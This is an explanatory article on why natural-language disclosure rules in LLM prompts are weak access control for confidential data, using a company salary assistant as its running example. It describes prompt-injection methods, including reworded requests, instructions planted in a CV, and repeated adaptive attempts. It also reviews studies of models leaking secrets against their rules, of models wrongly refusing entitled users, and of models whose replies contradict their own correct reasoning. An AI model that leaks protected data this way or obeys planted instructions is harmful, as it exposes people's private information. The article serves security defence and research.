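# Natural-language instructions as access control for confidential data in LLM applications

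## What it means to protect data with an instruction

A disclosure rule is a natural-language instruction that tells a large language model who may learn which data. Developers write one when an application needs confidential information to work. They put the information in the model's input, along with a sentence restricting what the model may reveal. In the simplest applications of this kind, that sentence is the only restriction.

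Take a staff assistant, a chat tool for a company of 40 people. When someone types a question, the tool assembles a single text and sends it to the model. The text holds, in this order:

1. the disclosure rule, "tell employees only their own salary; tell HR managers any salary";
2. 40 salary records, each with a name, a job title and a yearly figure;
3. the user's message, which might ask what a named colleague in sales earns.

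The model should give the figure to an HR manager or to the colleague herself, and refuse anyone else without revealing anything. The figure is in the model's input in all three cases.

### The text the model works from

A language model is a program that takes text and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer one, a few digits or a punctuation mark. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. All the text the model receives for one response is its context. The model keeps nothing between responses, so the application has to resend any earlier remark that still matters.

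Applications divide the context into messages and label each with a role. The system prompt holds the developer's instructions. It comes before the user's messages, and the user usually cannot see it. Other labels mark what the user typed, what the model replied earlier and what other programs returned. Companies train their models to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over any in retrieved text. This trained tendency is known as the instruction hierarchy, and no separate software blocks lower-ranked instructions.

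The 40 records could have reached the context by several routes. A developer might paste them into the system prompt. The application might also search the company's files and add any passages that match the question. A search for "sales team" can return a payroll sheet as readily as an organisation chart. Many models can also call tools, such as a query to the HR database, and the output is added to the context, including columns nobody asked for. Some assistants keep memories, notes saved from one conversation for use in later ones. If all staff share these memories, a figure that an HR manager discussed in March can appear in an engineer's context in April. So the developer who writes the rule may not know exactly what data it will have to cover.

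### What access control requires

Access control decides, for each request, whether the requester may have the data, and enforces the decision. The classic account of what the enforcing part needs came from a problem much like the staff assistant's. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how to keep a malicious user who was authorized to use the system from getting data he wasn't authorized to see.

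A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. For the staff assistant, the table would have 40 columns, one per salary record. An ordinary employee's row would hold one "read" entry, and an HR manager's row would hold 40.

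Anderson set three requirements for any implementation. It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise an attacker could change the answers it gives. The system must always invoke it, because any program that can bypass it becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works. All three requirements depend on Anderson's explicit assumption that the system already has a positive identification of every user. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes in its glossary between authentication, which verifies who is making a request, and authorization, which grants that party access to certain information.

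A payroll database can meet, or nearly meet, these requirements. The employee signs in, the query runs under her identity, and the database returns her row but not the other 39. The program that writes the reply never receives those other rows, so it cannot reveal them, whatever she types afterwards. In 1972, Anderson thought a secure query system was feasible even on the machines of the time, provided that the check was part of the system's design and covered every reference to the data, and that users could do nothing except run queries. He warned that someone could still hide a trap door in the underlying software.

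The staff assistant instead gives the model all 40 rows, along with an instruction not to mention 39 of them. This is closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, which means letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. Under a disclosure rule, the model already has access to the data when it starts to write, and whether it releases the information depends on how it responds to the instruction.

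The rule is present in every context, but it does not meet the requirement on Anderson's list that every access be checked. The access happens when the application gives the model the records, and nothing checks that step, since all 40 arrive whoever is asking. The rule can only affect what the model writes later, and no component compares that reply with a table of permissions. The rule influences the next token along with everything else in the context.

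The rule is worse at resisting tampering. Users of the staff assistant cannot delete it, but every message they send adds text to the same sequence, and that text also influences the reply. The protection Anderson had in mind depends on keeping the mechanism where users cannot write.

A disclosure rule does not meet the requirement of small size, even though that is the requirement it seems to satisfy best. The salary rule is 11 words long and anyone can check it, but the model that enforces it consists of billions of numerical parameters that no one can read through as an auditor reads a program. Anderson judged a commercial operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions too big to verify. He also argued that trying to break a system cannot substitute for verification, because when a team of hired attackers fails, the next team may be better, so the system's security remains unknown.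 That argument counts against any claim of proof from testing, but testing can still be used to estimate how often a rule fails under stated conditions.

Failures of an instruction are also less likely to be reported than failures of a permission list. A permission list that denies access by default tends to fail by refusing someone who was entitled to the data, and that person complains. A model that already has the data and is told to withhold it can reveal it anyway, and an employee who learns a colleague's salary this way has little reason to report it.

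### Who is asking

A bare staff assistant does not meet Anderson's assumption about identity, because the model's only information about the requester is text. If the application sends only the typed message, an employee who writes that she runs HR gives the model the same information the real head of HR would.

An application can address false claims about identity with an ordinary sign-in. It then looks up the user's role and writes the user's identity and role into the system prompt, where the user cannot edit them. A false claim in the user's message will then at least contradict the system prompt. This adds authentication, but the model still handles authorization, deciding as it generates text whether that role permits access to a particular record. The user's message is part of the model's input, so a persuasive argument for an exception can still affect that decision.

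### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Security researchers use the term "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, for cases where text from a user, a document or a tool makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. In a direct injection, the user supplies the text. For example, an employee might get a colleague's salary from the staff assistant by presenting her question as something the rule was never meant to cover. In an indirect injection, the text is inside material that the assistant processes for somebody else. A job applicant who never uses the assistant might plant instructions in a CV, so that when an HR manager asks the assistant to draft a reply to the applicant, the draft includes staff salaries that the manager is entitled to see but the applicant is not.

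Web developers know a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. They largely solved it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that such a fix may never exist for language models, because a model draws no inherent distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. He proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He grants that training a model to rank instructions, or marking off untrusted text, can make attacks harder, but he concluded in December 2025 that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

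The phrase "confused deputy" comes from a 1970s incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. Its operators had given a compiler, a program that translates users' code, permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed it, and the billing data was lost. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* explains that the compiler had some authority from the operators and some from the user, but no way to specify which to use for each file.

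The staff assistant is in the same position. Its developer gave it access to 40 salaries so that it can serve HR managers, and it has the same access when it serves an employee who may see only one. If she asks it to write up the sales team's budget, it may use the team's individual salaries simply because they are there, even though no one has attacked it. Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable ticket that both names a file and carries the permission to use it, so that the compiler would write the user's output only where the user could have written it. The equivalent for the assistant would be to fetch salaries outside the model, with the requester's permissions. A capability cannot restrict which records the model uses once all 40 are in a single context.

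### The standard advice, and why developers write the rules anyway

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of software risks that many security teams use as checklists. Its entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. One of the entry's sample prompts is a disclosure rule that tells the model to refuse any request for information about another user. OWASP expects attackers to work out many such rules by watching how the application behaves, even if they never see the wording. But it sees the serious risk in applications that keep sensitive data where it should not be and leave authorization to the model. It advises developers to perform authorization checks in deterministic software that someone can audit. Where tasks need different levels of access,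 it recommends separate agents, each with the least privilege its task requires.

In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang calls system prompts "basically public" and argues that OWASP should list keeping security controls outside the model as its first mitigation instead of its fourth.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list in August. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the new edition renames the system prompt entry "hidden context exposure" and extends it to any context not meant for the user that an attacker can read back. The entry now also covers a payroll sheet that the staff assistant retrieves. Prompt injection again ranks first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the number of recorded incidents is relatively low. The low count is weak evidence that data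 like salaries are safe, because a disclosure can go unnoticed. The ranking also gives no failure rate, since it is based on practitioners' judgement of risk.

Developers still write disclosure rules because a sentence takes little effort to write, takes effect with the next request and applies even to text that carries no permission labels, such as an old email thread. It can also express distinctions that are hard to capture in a list of users and files. Hemken, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Large Language Model Keep My Secrets?*, give the example of a calendar that a close colleague may see all of when arranging a meeting, while an outside business partner may see only certain free slots. They also describe a request for data about a security breach, which seems appropriate from the IT security team but odd from marketing. People make such judgements without a table of permissions,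 and a developer can hope that a model will too.

Language that handles vague cases is itself vague, though. Hemken and colleagues had 23 master's students decide whether to grant requests for company data. Half saw only the request, and their decisions matched the dataset's labels 56% of the time, not far above chance. The others also saw the written rule for each case and matched the labels 79% of the time. A model generated the scenarios and labels, which the researchers then checked by hand, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the labels. Still, about one decision in five differed from the intended one even with the rule, in a study that assumed authenticated requesters and ruled out trickery.

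The salary rule needs none of this flexibility. "Own record, or all records for HR" fits in the permission table described above, and a database can enforce it exactly. An instruction to the staff assistant can only help contain accidents and errors. Anderson wrote that the controls in the operating systems of 1972 had the same purpose, because their designers had assumed a benign environment.

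## How a language model handles a rule and the data under it

A disclosure rule affects a language model's output only through the calculation the model makes for each token it generates. The salaries and the user's question enter that calculation in the same way as the rule.

### From the context to the next token

Suppose an engineer asks what a named colleague in sales earns. The application joins the question to the system prompt, which contains the rule and 40 records, and inserts special tokens that mark each message's start and role. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. The rule becomes about 15 numbers, the records several hundred, and the question about ten. These numbers form one sequence, and the model has no separate store for rules.

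The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through dozens of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which let the vector at one position take in information from other positions. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, write the standard operation of one head as

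attention(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

The query q is a vector that the model computes for the position collecting the information. Each position that this one can draw on has a key, which is a row of K, and a value, which is a row of V. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score for each position, then divides each score by the square root of d, the length of a key, to keep the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

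Just before the reply begins, this average combines information from the rule, the colleague's record and the question. Training may have shaped the queries and keys so that "only their own salary" gets a large weight whenever a salary question arrives, but the weight also depends on how the engineer words the question. No setting guarantees the rule a minimum weight or reduces a forbidden record's weight to zero.

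After the last layer, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. A second softmax turns those scores into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token.

### A toy case

Small differences in these scores can matter a great deal, as a case with invented numbers shows. Suppose the reply can open with only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a disclosure, and that the engineer's plain question gives them scores of 8 and 3. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the probability of disclosure is

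e³ / (e⁸ + e³) = 1 / (1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.7%

Only the lead of 5 matters, so scores of 108 and 103 would give the same probability. If the engineer rewords the question to resemble a routine payroll task and the lead falls to 2, the probability of disclosure becomes 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%. Disclosure is then 18 times as likely, although the rule, the records and the engineer's permissions are the same.

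These figures assume that the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Many applications restrict the choice. A common method keeps only the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95%, and discards the rest. Greedy decoding always takes the single most probable token. The probability of disclosure in the toy case then depends on the method as well as the lead:

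| Lead of refusal over disclosure | Plain sampling | Sampling with a 95% cut-off | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| −1 | 73% | 73% | 100% |

Under greedy decoding, the toy assistant refuses both of the engineer's questions no matter how often he repeats them. But if another wording makes disclosure even slightly more probable than refusal, the assistant discloses every time anyone uses that wording.

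The model repeats the calculation for each token in the reply, so a reply that starts as a refusal can go on to mention that the colleague earns more than the team's average. If the reply starts with "Her salary is", the figure in her record becomes by far the most likely continuation. The chance of a disclosure failure is therefore the combined probability of a very large number of possible replies that disclose the data, and it can't be determined by reading the rule.

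### What a guarantee would require

A guarantee would have to cover every possible wording. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced a way to state such a guarantee, called non-interference. They defined one group of users as not interfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. For confidential data, this means that what an unauthorized person observes must not depend on the secret.

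A language model picks its output partly at random, so the condition has to apply to probabilities. For every request u that the engineer might send, every possible reply y, and any two values s and s′ of his colleague's salary, it requires

P(y | u, s) = P(y | u, s′)

Two hypothetical copies of the company differ only in this salary, which is 52,000 in the first and 61,000 in the second. If each possible reply is as likely in the first company as in the second, whatever the engineer types, then no reply can help him work out which salary is the real one.

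A payroll database that returns only the engineer's own row meets this condition, at least for the content of the reply, because the program that writes the reply receives the same input in both companies. The staff assistant's model receives different inputs. The tokens of the colleague's salary have their own keys and values, which affect the weighted averages from the first layer onward. An instruction can shift the scores heavily towards refusal, but the salary remains in the calculation. The probabilities would be equal only if the salary's effects cancelled out exactly for every possible request. An instruction does not ensure this, so even refusals can carry statistical traces of a secret.

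A system can violate non-interference without leaking anything useful. If the probability of a refusal is 99.30% in one company and 99.31% in the other, the engineer learns almost nothing from a single reply. Non-interference is also stricter than many companies want. For example, an employer may choose to publish its total wage bill, which depends on every salary. Still, without non-interference or some weaker proven limit, the design gives no reason to assume that leaks are rare, so anyone who claims they are needs measurements.

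### Why a nonzero probability is not the problem

A softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, but this alone does not make a disclosure rule unreliable. The same softmax gives some probability to a wrong answer to 2 + 2. Similarly, security engineers use passwords even though anyone might guess one.

The difference is in what the owner can know about that chance. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If a bank chooses the PIN at random and blocks the card after three wrong entries, a thief with no other information has a 3 in 10,000 (0.03%) chance of success, whichever three numbers he tries. The bank can lower this bound by adding a digit. The bound fails if customers choose their birthdays or if the block does not work, but the bank can state the assumptions behind it and check them.

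The staff assistant's owner has no comparable number. In the toy case, the probability was 0.7% for one wording and 12% for another, and the attacker chooses the wording. Limiting each employee to three questions a day would help, but it would not bound the risk, because nobody knows how likely the three most effective questions are to succeed. Greedy decoding does not bound it either, because it makes the probability zero for some contexts and 100% for others, and the owner does not know which are which.

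### Why SQL injection has a structural fix

David C's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection depends on the same difference. In a parameterised query, the developer sends the command with a placeholder for the input. The database determines what the command will do and treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, such as a name to compare with the names on file, so the developer does not need to predict what attackers will type.

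A language model does not settle the meaning of the developer's instruction before other text in its input can affect it. David C warns that blocking known attack phrases does not make up for this, because an attacker can rephrase without limit.

This argument is about guarantees and doesn't establish how often models fail. A model with no inherent boundary could still be very hard to mislead in practice. Researchers have studied how hard current models are to mislead, both by looking inside them and by testing their behaviour.

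### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues looked inside three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral) to find out why instructions to keep a secret fail. The secret in their study was the system prompt itself. For each model they combined 10 system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 attack requests, which makes 200,000 cases. They then compared the clear leaks with the clear refusals, using this ratio:

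defence attention ratio = A(rule) / (A(rule) + A(attack))

Here A is the average attention that the reply's tokens place on each token of the defensive instruction or the attack, usually in the model's last layer. A ratio of 0.5 means the two get equal attention per token. The ratio tended to be lower in successful attacks than in failed ones, starting with the first token of the reply. The researchers call this shift of attention from the defensive instruction to the attack "attention drift".

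The researchers traced the difference through the steps of the attention formula. The vectors for the rule and the attack were almost the same size at the start. A clear gap appeared when the model multiplied queries by keys, which the researchers attribute to the query matching the current request better than a standing rule. In Mistral, 8.7% of the attack's tokens received a score of zero or more, compared with 5.8% of the rule's tokens. Those scores averaged 0.62 for the attack and 0.52 for the rule. The researchers argue that the softmax then turns this small advantage into a large one.

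The amplification step is less convincing than the rest. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so a score of zero has no special effect, and a difference of 0.1 changes the relative weight of two tokens by only about 10%. A few very high scores could explain the large final gap, but the averages do not show whether they do.

The evidence that attention drift causes leaks is correlational. It comes from comparing attention in successful and failed attacks, not from changing attention alone and observing the result. Low attention to the rule may lead to a leak, but the model may also attend more to the rule because it has already begun to refuse.

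The proposed defence inserts trained vectors after the rule. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the average leak score from 6.1 to 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. But the training rewarded attention to the rule together with a set refusal phrase and normal behaviour on harmless requests. Practice at refusing could explain much of the improvement, so the result does not show how much attention to the rule contributed.

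There is causal evidence for a different internal signal. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors from just before the reply to predict whether the model would follow the system prompt or a user who contradicted it. The best classifier reached 97% balanced accuracy. One that saw only the type of conflict and the style of the messages reached 80%, so the vectors contained more than those surface features.

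The researchers then added a fixed vector to the model's twelfth layer while it was writing, and the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%. So at least in this model, the internal state they changed influences which instruction the model follows. But the vector that best separated the two outcomes raised the share only to 16%, which shows that a signal can predict a model's behaviour well without being a good way to control it. The experiment covered four conflicts about matters such as whether to reply in JSON or plain text, and the researchers leave open whether the result carries over to safety-critical rules.

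### Training a model to rank instructions

The main argument for relying on a disclosure rule is that models can be trained to obey it. Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 and trained models to follow it. OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the policy exactly. The policy starts with the set of all possible replies. It goes through the messages in order of rank and keeps only the replies that satisfy each one, ignoring any message that would leave no replies. In the staff assistant, the salary rule first removes every reply that reveals the colleague's salary to the engineer. No remaining reply satisfies his request for the figure, so a compliant model ignores the request. A request to write up the sales team's budget leaves many acceptable replies, and the model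 has to find one that reveals no individual salary.

A model would enforce the salary rule if it always followed this policy and had correct information about the requester. Training can only make a model more likely to follow the policy.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each exercise contains a high-ranking instruction, such as an order to keep a password or PIN secret, and a gap for a conflicting message. An attacking model without safety guardrails fills the gap, testing messages on the current version of the model in training and revising them based on the results. Python code then checks whether the response broke the high-ranking instruction. In some exercises, the model is told that the password is not confidential, and a refusal counts as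 a failure. Otherwise, the model could score well by refusing every question about passwords.

The training improved most results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Keeping a hidden answer from a student, rule in the system message | 96% | 99% |
| Keeping a password in the Gandalf test, rule in the system message | 99% | 99% |
| Tensor Trust, developer's rule against a user's attack | 76% | 91% |
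| Tasks on which a human attacker succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Individual human attempts that succeeded | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The human attackers were 127 paid workers who could refine their attempts and usually competed for a share of a $510 bounty. They succeeded on more than a third of their tasks against the original model, which had scored 99% on the Gandalf password test. The tasks differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to distrust a high score against a fixed list of attacks.

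The last two rows also show how repeated attempts can turn a small failure rate into a large one. After training, about 4 attempts in 1,000 succeeded, but the attackers averaged 52 attempts per task and eventually broke the rule in 11.7% of tasks. These rates cover more than the disclosure of secrets, because the 19 types of task also included rules about banned words and output formats.

Guo and colleagues also trained a second model to attack the finished one. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually as it trained. The improved defence came with a modest decline in the model's performance in ordinary conversations. The share in which graders preferred its answer to that of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

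Another approach is to train models to reason about which instruction takes priority before they answer. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 7,192 exercises, half of which contained a conflict between the system prompt and the user. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the conflict portion of IHEval, a benchmark for the instruction hierarchy, from 46% to 63%. For the stronger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a written reminder to consider which message ranked higher raised the score from 71% to 91%, and the training raised it only to 92.5%. Extra wording can therefore help a lot, at least in tests where the conflicts are explicit and users do not adapt their messages.

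### How consistently models follow the ranking

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, running each scenario five times. They work for HiddenLayer, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the weaknesses of language models. When a user's instructions conflicted with a rule in the system prompt, the configurations followed the rule in 84.6% of cases on average, with each type of rule weighted equally. On average, they resisted instructions hidden in tool outputs in 69.6% of cases.

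The closest match to the salary rule is the category of disclosure restrictions that a user's request challenges. Average compliance there was 82.0%, but models varied widely:

| Model | Disclosure rule kept against a user's request | Disclosure restriction kept against text in a tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4, medium reasoning | 95.5% | 100.0% |
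| GPT 5.2, medium reasoning | 78.7% | 99.6% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 56.0% | 2.1% |

Several of these models now have successors, so the figures are better evidence of how much models vary than of how any current product performs. A claim that language models do or do not protect confidential data means little without naming the model. Developers also can't assume that a model that resists attacks from its users will resist attacks from a planted document.

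Compliance also depended on the rule's wording. When models with a plain rule received a direct request, compliance averaged 78.3% across all rule types. It rose to 93.2% when the rule also forbade encoded answers and told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Compliance was 85.0% when the researchers prescribed an exact refusal as well, but a response then had to contain that refusal to pass, so the lower score does not show that models broke the original rule more often.

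Models followed the rules slightly less often when a request led to a violation indirectly than when it asked for one openly, averaging 83.1% compliance against 85.8%. For Grok 4.20, the difference was 10 points. This matters for the staff assistant because a request for a sales budget can break a rule without mentioning it. McCauley and colleagues used prepared scenarios with a single user message, so their figures do not cover an attacker who adapts over repeated attempts.

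#### When the system prompt has no special authority

Some models are no more likely to follow an instruction when it is in the system prompt than when it is in the user's message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions on formatting, language and style. They ran each pair once with one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and once with both in the user's message. The difference in compliance between the two runs shows how much authority the system prompt adds.

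They found three patterns:

- Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-E4B followed an instruction more often when it came from the system prompt, by 45, 20 and 19 percentage points.
- Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-E2B showed almost no difference. Gemma-3-27B's message format has no separate system role and places the developer's text in the user's turn, which may explain its result.
- Two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B followed an instruction less often when it came from the system prompt, by 15 to 29 points.

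Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. All eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, so the difficulty of the instructions does not explain the results. The models are fairly small and none of the instructions protected a secret, but the study shows that developers need to check whether the system role has any effect in their chosen model.

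A system prompt differs from a user's message in three ways at once: it comes first, it has a different role marker, and it usually reads like a policy. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) kept the text of each instruction the same and varied only its delivery, collecting nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and on whether its reasoning mode was on. When the instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

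In tasks about choosing a tool or a place to save a file, an operator's policy prevailed less often when it was in the actual system or developer message than when it was in a user message labeled as coming from the operator. Every model tested showed this gap, which ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The tasks did not involve confidential data, and the study did not include the leading commercial models. But for the models it covers, moving the salary rule into the system prompt does not guarantee better compliance and could make it worse.

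#### Where a reasoning model goes wrong

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their reply, and researchers can examine these steps when a rule fails. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) divided the task into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving any conflict between them, and writing a reply that follows the decision. They tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, inserting zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a rule and the message that conflicted with it.

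Longer conversations generally led to more failures, especially with rules about form and content. With no added exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed by resolving the conflict wrongly, but as the conversation grew, it increasingly failed by overlooking the rule. The pattern was different in tests that involved protecting secret strings or refusing access, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly at the last stage, when its reasoning had reached the correct decision but its reply did not follow it.

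In one case, a user asked a model to restate its instructions in another form. The model's reasoning included a reminder that the response must not contain a secret access code, but the response revealed the code anyway. A rule restricting access to salaries could fail in the same way, even if a log of the model's reasoning showed a correct interpretation of the rule.

In a smaller experiment, a model often broke a rule even though it could recognize violations. The system prompt told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and the user later asked for a reply in French. Compliance with the English-only rule fell from 61.7% with one intervening exchange to zero with eight. When asked directly whether the messages conflicted, or whether a response broke the rule, the model was almost always correct. So even if a model explains the salary rule perfectly, the developer has learned little about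 whether it will follow the rule.

The diagnosis depends on how another model classifies the written reasoning. Kariyappa and Suh treat that reasoning as useful evidence but acknowledge that it may not faithfully reflect the underlying computation.

### Separating instructions from data

Some researchers have tried to add the boundary that David C says is missing. McCauley and colleagues credit Zverev and colleagues with defining and measuring the separation of instructions from data as a distinct property. Wu and colleagues proposed encoding each token's source in its input vector. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the model learns an additional vector for each role and adds it to the vector of every token from that role. A word from the user then enters the first layer with a different vector from the same word in the system prompt.

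A difference between roles in the input does not ensure that the model uses it properly. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that methods for teaching models to separate roles often produce superficial shortcuts. According to Laddha and colleagues, one such shortcut is relying on how close text is to the start of the input. A model that does this would appear to follow the system prompt in ordinary tests, because the system prompt nearly always comes first.

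Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) instead used training examples to pursue separation in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*. In each of their 9,544 exercises, the system prompt and the user's message each contain an instruction to process the other. For example, the system prompt might contain an instruction to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message contains an instruction to swap capitals and small letters in the system prompt. The correct response is to put the user's message inside tags as text, without following the instruction in it.

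The researchers compared each model's performance under conflict with its performance without conflict, expressed as a percentage, on four benchmarks that the training had not covered. After training, this percentage rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. Average performance on tasks without conflict changed little. The researchers did not test attacks designed against the newly trained models, so the results do not show how much of the improvement would remain under such attacks.

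Perfectly separating instructions from data would solve only part of the staff assistant's problem. It would stop the model from following instructions in a job applicant's CV. But an engineer who asks for a colleague's salary is making the request through the proper channel, and the salary records are already data. The model would still have all 40 records in its input and would have to decide whether the engineer may see the one requested.

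## Defining a disclosure failure and its rate

To count how often the staff assistant breaks the salary rule, testers must first know the right answer to each request. The 11-word rule makes that answer clear for some requests but not others.

### Turning the rule into a policy table

The salary rule names a requester and a record. A policy that testers can use also needs a purpose, because an HR manager who may see every salary may not put them in a letter to a job applicant. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the people involved, the type of information and the terms on which it passes between them. Purpose covers only part of those terms, but it is enough for salaries:

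| Requester | Record | Purpose | Permitted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Own | Any | Exact figure |
| Employee | A named colleague's | Any | Refusal that gives no information about the figure |
| HR manager | Anyone's | HR work | Exact figure |
| HR manager | Anyone's | Text for someone else | Only what the recipient may see |
| Employee | Own and Ana's | "Is Ana paid more than me?" | Refusal |
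| Employee | A team's | Average or range | Only figures the company publishes |
| Line manager outside HR | A team member's | Pay review | Refusal and referral to HR |
| Employee acting for an HR manager | Anyone's | A delegated task | Refusal, unless the sign-in system records the delegation |

The first three rows follow from the rule's wording. The others are decisions, and another company could reasonably make them differently.

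The question about Ana can be answered without a figure, but an engineer who earns 58,000 learns from a "yes" that she earns more than that. Even an average lets each member of a two-person team work out the other's salary. A range is worse because its two ends are the actual salaries of two people. The rule treats the line manager as an ordinary employee, although many companies would let her see her own team's pay.

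Some cases may have no answer that everyone accepts. Hemken and colleagues also measured how much the students in their experiment agreed. An average of 84% chose the majority answer to a request when they could see the written rule, compared with 72% when they couldn't. The data's owner should therefore decide the disputed cases before the test starts. Otherwise the failure rate will partly reflect how the testers interpreted the rule.

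### Grades of disclosure

Suppose that Ana earns 61,000 and that the engineer knows all salaries in the company are whole thousands from 40,000 to 80,000. Before he asks anything, 41 values are possible. A disclosure can take several forms:

| Grade | Example | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | "Ana earns 61,000." | 1 |
| Partial | "Her salary starts with a 6." | 10 |
| Encoded or translated | The figure written out in French | 1 |
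| Paraphrased | "She gets about 5,083 a month before tax." | 1 |
| Confirming a guess | "Yes, 61,000 is right." | 1 |
| Denying a guess | "No, it isn't 60,000." | 40 |
| Inference from permitted answers | Two team averages | 1 |

The form of a disclosure does not reliably indicate how much the engineer learns. A translated figure is as damaging as a verbatim one. He learns almost nothing from a single denial, but a series of them can narrow the possibilities. Testers should record both the form of each disclosure and how much it reveals, because a text search for "61,000" would miss most of these replies.

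The last row requires a policy that allows averages, such as one that lets staff see the average pay of any team of four or more. In May, the five people in sales average 54,000, which makes a total of 270,000. In June, Ana moves to marketing and the remaining four average 52,250, a total of 209,000. If nobody's pay has changed, the difference of 61,000 is Ana's pay. The replies giving these averages both comply with the policy, so a tester who scores responses one at a time will find no disclosure failure. The fault is in the policy, so a model that followed instructions more reliably would not fix it.

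### Refusing someone who is entitled

An assistant that refuses every request never discloses a salary, but it breaks the part of the rule that requires it to give employees their own figure and HR managers any figure. Wrongful refusal is therefore a second error, and testers should report its rate beside the disclosure failure rate. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) uses a single test of whether models follow database permissions, which requires them both to refuse unauthorized requests and to answer authorized ones.

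*ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) is the closest published match to the salary rule. In its fictional company, employees may see their own data, supervisors may also see the data of people they supervise, and HR staff may see everyone's. Each prompt contained the rule, the record in question and five other records. The researchers sorted responses into correct answers, leaks, wrongful refusals and errors, such as an invented salary or a reply in the wrong format.

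The error category is necessary because a model can avoid leaking a secret just by failing at the task. GPT-4o mini had the lowest combined rate of leaks and wrongful refusals among the seven models, at 18%, but only 46% of its responses were correct, and the other 36% were errors. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures are out of date, but errors could hide a tendency to leak in any model.

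Overall accuracy doesn't show how a system's errors divide between wrongly granting access and wrongly refusing it. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports two systems with similar accuracy, 75% and 78%, that wrongly granted access in 58% and 26% of forbidden cases. The 58% figure varied a great deal between runs.

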